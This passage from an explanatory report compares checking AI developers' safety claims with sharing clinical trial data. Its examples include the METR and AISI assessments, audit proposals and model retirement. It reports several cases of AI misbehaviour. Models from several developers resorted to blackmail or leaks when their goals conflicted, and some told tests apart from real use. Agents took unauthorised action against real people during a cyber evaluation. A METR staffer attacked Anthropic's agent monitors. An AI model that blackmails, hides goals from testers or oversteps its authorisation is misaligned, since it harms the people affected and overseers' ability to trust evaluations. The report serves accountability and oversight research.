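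The public sentence was consistent with 1.97, but METR found that it understated the acceleration and that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Like the esketamine article that Siebert's team called spin, the sentence was more reassuring than the underlying numbers.

The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy uses a factor of two as a warning threshold. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), a model crosses the threshold if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the threshold already.

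Cotra, a METR employee who neither worked on the assessment nor saw the unredacted report, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. That same week, Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, five days after METR published, the company said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The timing doesn't show that METR's work changed Anthropic's position, which had already begun to shift.

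#### What readers cannot check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but METR could disclose when it did so and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. According to the report, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said its aim was to withhold confidential information that could help other developers go faster.

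That concern is reasonable and not only commercial, because publishing a recipe for faster AI research could speed up the whole industry. But the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", in METR's words. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check and wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

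METR's is the only published outside analysis of Anthropic's internal figures so far. A second outside team would help readers see how much the results depend on the analysts. Readers could see this when Yale gave two teams the data on Medtronic's bone graft protein and the teams' estimates of the cancer risk differed noticeably. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praised Anthropic for allowing METR's investigation but endorsed a proposal that Congress subpoena the company to see the rest.

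### A test that supported OpenAI's cyber rating

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, rates its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. A model is rated "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out this level. It later rated both GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, as Critical.

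AISI tested both models on its hardest simulated company network and published the results on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Both models broke into the network unaided in every run they completed. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. AISI concluded that the results supported the Critical rating.

The test was easier than a real attack in some respects. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. These are good reasons not to treat the success rate as a forecast, but they matter less in judging whether the models have the ability at all.

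*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate outside evaluation by the security firm Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the firm's hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category.

OpenAI had rated its own products as more dangerous. A company has less reason to exaggerate a danger than to play it down, although a high danger rating also makes a model look powerful. AISI's agreement is therefore good evidence about these two models, but it does little to show that outsiders would confirm a developer's claim that a model is safe.

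AISI also needed a version of each model with its safeguards off. The public can't get these versions, so an independent researcher with an ordinary account could not have repeated the test. Wider access would also risk harms that re-analysing an old trial can't cause. In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during one of its routine cyber evaluations.

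### One model, two verified scores

A trustworthy outsider can verify two very different scores for the same model. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test run by the nonprofit ARC Prize. When it launched in March 2026, humans could solve all of its environments and leading AI models scored below 1%.

In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports a score of 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard setup. OpenAI's model is therefore either about nine points behind Anthropic's or the first to get a perfect score, depending on which setup is reported.

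Both figures are correct, but they measure different things, as do the two ways of counting dropouts in the migraine trial. The standard setup is better for comparing models because it tests them all under the same conditions. The adapted setup is better for finding out what a model can do, since a customer or a criminal would also adjust the tools around it until it worked well.

The same issue affects tests of dangerous abilities. AISI found that letting AI agents use more computing power changes their measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks they can solve and how fast the field seems to be advancing. A developer that wanted a reassuring score could give its model little computing power and a clumsy setup, and an outsider who faithfully reproduced the test would get the same score.

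### Claims that questions cannot settle

Testers can prove that a model is able to do something dangerous by getting it to do so, but proving that it has no hidden goal is much harder. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that no amount of questioning can prove this, because a model that hides a goal during testing gives the same answers as a model that never had one.

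| Claim | Is the model's behaviour enough to test it? |
|---|---|
| The model's bias or error rate stays within a set limit | Yes |
| The model has a particular ability | Yes |
| The model has no hidden objective | No |
| The model does not deceive | No |

If evaluators run 3,000 independent tests and the model never misbehaves, they can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than one in 1,000 similar situations. But this holds only if the model acts the same way outside the tests. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which models from several developers resorted to blackmail or leaked information when their goals conflicted with their instructions, and in which models could tell a test from real use. Similarly, someone who checks a clinical trial's calculations could miss that a clinic invented some of its patients.

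The argument applies most strongly to a model that conceals its goal perfectly. A less skilful model might slip up, so a clean record in varied and realistic tests should still lower an evaluator's suspicion, but it can't establish that the model has no hidden goal. Seth and Sankarapu find that laws and guidelines in many countries now call for evidence on questions of this kind.

They propose that evaluators also look inside the model. One method is a linear probe, a simple statistical test that searches a model's internal numbers for a pattern associated with, for example, deception. In one study they cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones.

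That is less useful if deception is rare. Among 100,000 answers of which 100 were deceptive, such a probe would catch at least 95 of them but also flag 999 honest ones, so only about 9% of the flagged answers would be deceptive. Evaluators could still use the probe to decide which answers to examine, but not to certify a model as honest. Seth and Sankarapu don't think such methods are ready to close the gap alone.

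In another study they cite, teams competed to find a model's hidden objective. Those with tools for examining its internals did much better than a team that had no access to the data. The comparison doesn't separate the value of the tools from the value of the data, but the successful teams had more access than an ordinary evaluator gets. Seth and Sankarapu want developers to add such access to their existing voluntary agreements, without waiting for new laws.

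### Proposals for regular audits

Brundage and colleagues want specialist auditors to verify developers' safety and security claims, much as accountants check a company's finances. The auditors would examine the whole company, not just one model, because a model can cause harm inside the company before its release and can be stolen if security is weak. They would review training records, internal decisions and the model's inner workings, and interview staff.

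The plan has four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues describe this level as the best existing practice as of January 2026 and recommend it for all developers of leading models. They say the most advanced companies should soon move up a level, where auditors would need more non-public information and rely less on company statements. At the highest level, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do this.

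METR's work at Anthropic later that year partly reached the second level. METR's evaluators had extensive internal data, but they still depended on Anthropic to supply it.

Brundage and colleagues propose protecting auditors' independence by requiring them to disclose their financial ties and imposing a waiting period on people moving between auditing and the industry. Standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor, and a new body would oversee the auditors. The company's board and sometimes its regulator would get the full report, while the public might see only a summary or a redacted version. Each finding would lapse once the company changed something the finding depended on.

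Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that already evaluate AI models or might sell audits, including METR, Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions. They have relevant experience and also stand to gain from more auditing.

Charnock and colleagues address a narrower problem. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for evaluators to have "appropriate" access but doesn't define it. They suggest three levels:

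| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions and answers only | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Some of its internal workings | Substantial | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | All of its internal workings | Comprehensive | A step-change in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

The levels would make it easier to compare evaluations, but each combines access to models with information about them, and evaluators can have one without the other. METR had extensive information about unreleased models for its November assessment but no direct access to them, so the assessment fits none of the three levels. Deeper access would also take up developers' staff time and raise the risk of leaks. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage both problems with methods from other industries,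 such as temporary accounts, logs of what evaluators open and a staff member assigned to help each evaluator.

Both proposals date from January 2026, and companies have since promised more outside checking. Anthropic reports that it and other developers signed a White House accord pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. EconoTimes quotes Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, cautioning that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

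### How often outsiders confirm developers' claims

Siebert and Naudet chose samples of drug trials in advance and counted how many conclusions held up. A comparable count of AI developers' claims is hard to find and may not exist.

Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, including three of single sections. This count comes from METR's list of its own publications, which gives only a partial tally of outside checks. Two of the reviews covered sections on automated research. In both, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophe was low, but it criticized the evidence in one section and the wording on acceleration in the other. A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. Later, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety group,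 ran a similar exercise at OpenAI. Both exercises revealed new weaknesses.

A fuller count would depend on what qualifies as a claim. AISI has published dozens of evaluations, but most report what a model did in AISI's own tests, not whether a particular statement by its developer was true. The cyber rating is unusual because OpenAI had defined the level in advance and AISI compared its result with that definition.

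The sample would also be skewed. All five of METR's risk-report reviews concern Anthropic, which invited the scrutiny. A company that expects an unfavourable review can decline to take part, and its claims would not be counted.

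## Which lessons carry over to closed AI models

The trial platforms are a useful precedent for checking AI developers' claims, but their rules may need changing before they suit a model. A finished trial leaves a fixed set of records, while a developer can run a model again, alter it or switch it off.

Writers on AI have already borrowed from medicine. Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, noted that a new drug can go through several years of testing before sale, while OpenAI's GPT-4 had six months. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, want researchers to report the exact version of a model, as clinical studies report a drug's lot number. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) applies the standards of medical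 trials to experiments with AI. These comparisons mostly concern how to run and report a study. The data platforms add experience with a later step, when outsiders ask a company for the records of a study it has already run.

### How the parts correspond

| In a drug trial | For a closed model | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Patient-level dataset | The stored model version and its test records | A model can give new answers, but a dataset can't supply new patients |
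| Completed case report forms | Full transcripts of the tests, including the model's written reasoning | Software records transcripts automatically, so copying errors are less likely |
| Analysis plan | Test plan fixed in advance | A developer can cheaply try out a test before writing the plan |
| Anonymisation | Redaction | Anonymisation protects patients, while redaction may protect the public or the company |
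| Sponsor's check of a request | Developer's approval | A developer may also vet the individual outsiders |
| Clinical study report | Internal risk report | Regulators routinely receive study reports, but few outsiders see a full risk report |

Transcripts, like case report forms, let outsiders check the labels behind a reported result. Suppose a developer reports that its model refused 4,900 of 5,000 harmful requests, or 98%. An outsider could confirm the percentage from a spreadsheet of yes-or-no marks, but the transcripts might show that in 200 of those "refusals" the model apologised and then gave the instructions anyway. The true rate would then be 94%, with 300 harmful answers instead of 100. In Study 329, the company's labels similarly hid suicidal behaviour from anyone who only repeated the calculations.

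Some evaluators are starting to get such records. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which the nonprofit's staff will work at OpenAI from early December 2026. They may read many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and the unedited reasoning of several models.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes that whoever builds a test should first publish what it will measure and how they will choose the tasks. Such a plan is harder to enforce than a trial's analysis plan. A drug company can't recruit thousands of patients, look at the results and start again unnoticed, but a developer could run 20 versions of a test overnight, pick the most flattering and register the plan the next morning. The plan therefore needs to come with a log of every earlier run. Charnock and colleagues point out that outside access to a stable version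 of the model would also make it harder for developers to report only their best runs.

Redacting a risk report creates a conflict of interest that anonymising patient data usually doesn't. Removing a patient's birth date seldom makes a drug look better, although Novo Nordisk's deletion of body weights did prevent a check on an important claim. An AI developer that redacts a risk report may be hiding a dangerous method, a trade secret or something embarrassing. Apollo Research, which is also assessing OpenAI's models, agreed to terms that address this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's explanation that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". This rule is sensible but hard to enforce when the evidence for an unfavourable finding is also confidential.

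OpenAI also approves the Transluce employees who take part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. At YODA, the company doesn't learn who requested its data. People who will see unreleased models need some vetting, but a developer could use that vetting to keep out its critics. An outside body could do the security checks instead.

### Where the comparison breaks down

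#### Models can answer again until they disappear

Outsiders can put new questions to a released model, so they depend less on company records than trial researchers do. But to check a developer's own result, they need the version of the model that the developer used.

Developers often shut down old versions of closed models. In *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) examined 74,029 papers on language technology published since 2018. They found 20,575 that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By June 2026, 71.6% of these papers relied on at least one version that its developer had marked for retirement, and 34.3% relied on at least one that had already been shut down. For 1,348 papers, every closed model they used from the three companies had been shut down.

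Only 14% of the mentions of closed models gave an exact version. A researcher who wants to repeat the other experiments may not know which version to ask for, even if the developer still has it. Dong and colleagues also cite an attempt to reproduce 85 studies that relied on OpenAI's models. None could be fully reproduced, partly because some model versions had been retired.

Where developers had set a retirement date, Wolfrath and colleagues found a median of 538 days between a medical research paper's publication and the retirement of the model it used. Some models are retired sooner, such as Claude Sonnet 3.5, which Anthropic released in June 2024 and retired in October 2025. A third of the 172 papers that used it were published after its retirement.

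These counts cover researchers' papers, not developers' safety claims. A developer may keep a private copy of a model it no longer offers, but outsiders need permission to use it. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) concludes that research on a closed model expires along with the model. A trial's dataset can also be lost, but preserving it doesn't require a company to keep an expensive service running.

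A model can also change while its name stays the same. Dong and colleagues cite evidence that a closed model's answers can drift substantially over time, and that resellers sometimes supply a different model from the one advertised. If an outsider's replication gives a different score, the developer may have made an error, or the outsider may have tested a different model. Anonymisation causes the same uncertainty when outsiders reanalyse trial data.

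#### Checks take longer than the gap between models

The team that re-analysed European drug approvals waited a median of 253 days for data. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026) and GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days later, on 17 November (Rojas, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, 2026). With the same 253-day wait, someone who had requested GPT-6 Astra's test records on launch day would receive them on 14 May 2027. If OpenAI kept releasing models every 75 days, it would have released three newer models by then.

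One gap between releases doesn't establish how quickly new models usually come out. A check that arrives after 253 days can't help anyone decide whether to release the model, but it would still have some value, because customers may still be using the older model and the developer may use the same faulty test on its successor. Late checks are more useful for drug trials, because doctors often prescribe the same drug for decades.

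#### Leaked weights can do new harm

Neither leaked patient records nor leaked model weights can be recalled, but a thief can do different things with them. Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without its safeguards and pass it on. Anderljung and colleagues warn that details of a model's size and training methods could also help malicious people build a similar one.

There is strong reason to restrict access to a model's weights, but most checks don't need them. An outsider who wants to count a model's refusals again needs the transcripts and the scoring rules. Even repeating the experiment requires only the model's answers. The main exceptions are checks of claims that a model has no hidden goal. Transcripts can also be dangerous, for instance if a model being tested explained how to make a biological weapon, so a few would have to stay in a secure environment.

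#### Regulators have less power over AI developers

Drug regulators decide whether a product reaches the market, but even that power doesn't guarantee a full check. The FDA repeats a company's calculations, while the EMA doesn't.

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose AI model, evaluate it, and appoint outside experts to help. The Act doesn't require developers to get approval before releasing a model, as drug companies must before selling a drug, and it gives independent researchers no right to the evidence. Charnock and colleagues say the "appropriate" access that the EU's code of practice calls for could mean current best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. They also note that developers often undergo outside assessments that no law requires.

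Voluntary access matters more for AI than for drugs, because far less outside checking would remain if AI developers stopped inviting evaluators in. If every trial data platform closed, the FDA would still check the trials behind new American drugs.

### Rules for checking a developer's claims

Experience with clinical trial data platforms suggests seven rules for verification requests, in which an outsider asks for the records needed to test a claim that the developer has published. These requests would cover much less than a right to study anything inside the company.

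| Rule | Finding from trials | How far trials support the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Developers have no veto over verification requests | YODA rejected none of its first 100 requests for Johnson & Johnson's data, and the company stayed | Moderately, since this is one company's experience |
| Every refusal is public, with a specific reason | Vivli's log shows that sponsors cited competition or their own papers in 15% of refusals | Moderately. A log exposes patterns, but nobody has shown that it reduces refusals |
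| Requests have deadlines | Researchers waited a median of 253 days for data from European approval trials | Strongly on the problem, but the right deadline for AI is a guess |
| Developers preserve the versions they tested | GSK still had most of Study 329's case report forms 14 years after the article | Mostly by analogy |
| Outsiders can see raw records | Labels hid suicidal behaviour in Study 329 | Moderately, from individual cases |
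| Re-analysts get paid whatever they find | 68% of early platform projects had no direct funding | Weakly. Nobody has tested whether payment produces more checks |
| Chance decides which claims to check | Published re-analyses changed 35% of conclusions, while finished studies of trials chosen by rule changed none | Strongly |

#### Who decides, and what the public learns

Anderljung and colleagues argue that whoever controls access has "de-facto veto power" over any outside check. OpenAI's recent pilot illustrates the problem. In September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the programme that followed appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce also states that it doesn't have employee-level access. It can ask for more access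 during the project, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Apollo had accused OpenAI of narrowing its four-month assessment. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reported that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Outsiders can't tell who is right. If an independent body had held the agreement and could rule on its meaning, Apollo and OpenAI could have taken the dispute there.

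Transluce can take complaints to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This is better than the arrangement at CSDR, where applicants have no appeal, but the committee still belongs to the organisation under assessment.

Beers and Toner describe an American bill, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, under which the National Science Foundation, a government research funder, would vet projects and social media companies would have to supply the data. A similar body for AI could hear a developer's security concerns but make the final decision itself. YODA's experience supports this most clearly for released models, because most of the drugs in its trials were already on sale. It offers much less guidance on models still in training.

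Removing the veto could lead developers to protect themselves by claiming less, if only published claims are open to checking. A drug company can't easily do this, because it must show that a drug works before selling it. For AI, the rule would work best where a law, a customer or the developer's own safety policy requires a definite claim, as with OpenAI's cyber rating.

The wording of a claim also affects how easily it can be checked. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes assessments designed to verify or falsify developers' safety claims. In the OpenAI pilot, Apollo is due to assess four such claims, including one that models have not tried to subvert controls during internal use. Transcripts could disprove that claim but never fully prove it. A claim such as "our monitors reviewed 99% of internal sessions and flagged fewer than ten attempts" would be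 easier to check.

Transluce plans to report which extra access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Reporting the effect on its conclusions would improve on Vivli's log, which gives a standard phrase instead of an explanation. But an evaluator that hopes to get access again may be reluctant to complain, so the body that handles requests should publish the decisions itself. It should also record withdrawals and cuts in scope, because a developer can obstruct a check without formally refusing it.

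#### How quickly, and for how long

Even a well-run trial platform would be too slow for AI. YODA's targets are 30 days for a decision and another 30 for delivery. Even if the contract took no time, that would leave an outsider only 15 of the 75 days between the two Astra models to do the work.

Contracts take time to negotiate. According to Mowshowitz, Altman made his promise on 12 September and OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, 65 days later. Developers and evaluators could avoid much of this delay by signing standard contracts before a model is ready. Charnock and colleagues also expect common standards to reduce negotiation. After signing, a developer should be able to hand over test records within days, since it had to compile them for its own report. A developer that missed the deadline could be required to mark the claim as unverified wherever it repeated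 it.

A developer could preserve a retired model without keeping it open to the public, by storing its weights and running it only when an approved evaluator needs it. Dong and colleagues note that the cost of keeping models available grows with the number on offer. How long to keep the weights is a matter of judgement. The 14-year gap between the original article on Study 329 and its re-analysis supports keeping them for decades, but stored weights are also a target for thieves. A few years would at least outlast the median of 538 days that Wolfrath's team found.

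If a developer won't keep a model version, it can still save the model's answers. Dong and colleagues suggest that researchers who use a closed model should release its answers, name an open-weight model that others can test instead, or state that exact replication will be impossible. For a developer's own safety claims, saved answers would be the most useful option, because outsiders could re-score them after the model is no longer available, just as researchers can reanalyze a trial's data after its patients have left.

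#### Raw records and money

Few outsiders have time to read every transcript, but they can estimate how many labels are wrong from a random sample. If an evaluator draws 299 transcripts at random and finds no wrong label, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all the labels are wrong. Study 329's re-analysts chose the forms most likely to reveal hidden harms, which was a poor way to estimate how common errors were across the whole trial. An evaluator could read a random sample to estimate the error rate, then search for the most worrying cases.

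Payment should not depend on the result. Anderljung and colleagues recommend assigning several teams to the same model and, ideally, rewarding those that expose flaws. Such rewards make sense for finding weaknesses that criminals could exploit, but when estimating how often developers' claims hold up, they would recreate the bias in published re-analyses. A flat fee and guaranteed publication would avoid that.

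Funding also matters. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. Brundage and colleagues want alternatives to the usual practice of companies paying their own auditors. Developers could pay into a common fund, and a separate body could choose and pay the evaluators. Johnson & Johnson's funding of YODA suggests that decisions can be independent even when a company provides the money, but a fund with several contributors would be less vulnerable to losing one of them.

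### How many claims to check

Suppose that 10% of developers' published safety claims would fail a proper check. If outsiders check *n* randomly chosen claims, the chance that all of them hold up is 0.9ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one failure, 0.9ⁿ must be no more than 0.05. That takes 29 checks, since 0.9ⁿ is about 0.052 with 28 checks and 0.047 with 29.

In the European approval study, only 16% of the trials requested yielded data. At that rate, outsiders would need to make about 180 requests on average to complete 29 checks.

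| Share of claims that would fail | Completed checks needed | Requests needed if 16% succeed | Requests needed if 80% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | About 90 | 18 |
| 10% | 29 | About 180 | 37 |
| 5% | 59 | About 370 | 74 |
| 1% | 299 | About 1,870 | 374 |

Raising the success rate from 16% to 80% cuts the number of requests needed to obtain the same number of records by four-fifths. It also reduces the bias that can arise when access depends on whether a claim is true, which more requests can't fix. At a 16% success rate, outsiders who request the records for 1,000 claims get 160. If 100 of the 1,000 claims would fail when checked, and access is unrelated to whether a claim is true, about 16 of the 160 will fail and the outsiders will correctly estimate a failure rate of 10%.

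Now suppose developers are more willing to open the records behind sound claims, so that only four of the 160 would fail. Even if the outsiders checked all 160, they would put the failure rate at 2.5%, a quarter of the true figure. If they had time for only 29 checks, their chance of finding at least one failure would drop from about 95% to just over half. The result would look reassuring, and the outsiders would find a hint of the bias only in the list of refusals, not in the completed checks.

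The calculation also assumes that the claims are independent. Twenty-nine claims from one developer's report may rely on the same testing software, so a single bug could invalidate them all. A better sample would include a few claims from each developer and cover several kinds of test. Trial researchers could start from the EMA's list of approved medicines, but AI developers' claims are scattered across launch announcements, technical reports and safety policies, so somebody would first need to compile a list.

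A second analyst would need to confirm any failure found, and a single failure wouldn't show how common failures are. The 10% figure is also arbitrary. A customer might accept that one in ten minor claims is wrong, but nobody should accept that rate for claims that a model can't help build a biological weapon. Lives depend on only a few claims, and it would be better to check all of those.

### What developers can object to

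#### Security

Every outsider with access is one more person an attacker could trick or bribe. The attack on METR shows that this danger is real. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators with access to a model without safeguards could also misuse it.

A trusted third party could vet an outside researcher's code, run it on the developer's real records and return only the result. OpenMined's pilots worked similarly, except that the data owner could reject any question. Letting the third party decide which questions to allow would remove the owner's veto without giving the researcher the records.

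This would work well for recounting refusals or recalculating a score, but much less well for discovering something unexpected. Study 329's re-analysts found unreported side effects by reading the forms, and they could not have written a program in advance to look for every one. A third party also can't tell whether the developer has handed over all its records without inspecting the original logs. Charnock and colleagues note a practical limit as well. Secure enclaves, the sealed computers used in one of the pilots, still require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

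For checks that require reading, evaluators could work at the developer's offices and on the developer's equipment, as METR's and Transluce's staff do. Security would be about as good as it is for employees. But the developer could see what the evaluators were examining, which CSDR's secure environment normally prevents.

#### Trade secrets

An evaluator who works for several developers may carry ideas from one to another without meaning to. Drug companies also worry about ideas reaching competitors this way. Contracts and waiting periods between jobs reduce the risk but can't remove it.

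Developers can also share a full report with a small group and publish a redacted one. OpenAI's safety committee will receive Transluce's complete findings, while the public version will leave out any results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. This protects secrets but prevents the public from judging some of the most important evidence. The committee could partly make up for that by stating publicly whether the omitted results would change the report's conclusions.

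*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* says that researchers should make weaker claims when confidentiality prevents them from sharing their data. Under this principle, an AI developer could keep its secrets as long as it didn't present a result that outsiders can't check as an established fact. It could say "Our tests found no sign of this ability, but nobody outside the company has seen them," but to say "The model does not have this ability," it would need evidence that someone else can examine.

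#### Cost

Checking research on a closed model takes up the time of the engineers who understand the system, and they are usually busy with the next model. A coordinator for each evaluation would help, and so would a guide to the records, which the German rectal cancer trial lacked.

Random sampling also limits the work for developers, who have to be ready for a check on any claim but will face only a few. If outsiders completed 29 checks a year across five developers, each developer would have about six. Recounting the refusals in a stored set of transcripts might take days. Testing whether a model has a hidden goal could take months, and Apollo has assigned six people for four months to its assessment at OpenAI. A fund that paid for both kinds of check would have to set aside far more for the longer kind, or evaluators would have good reason to choose only the easy claims.
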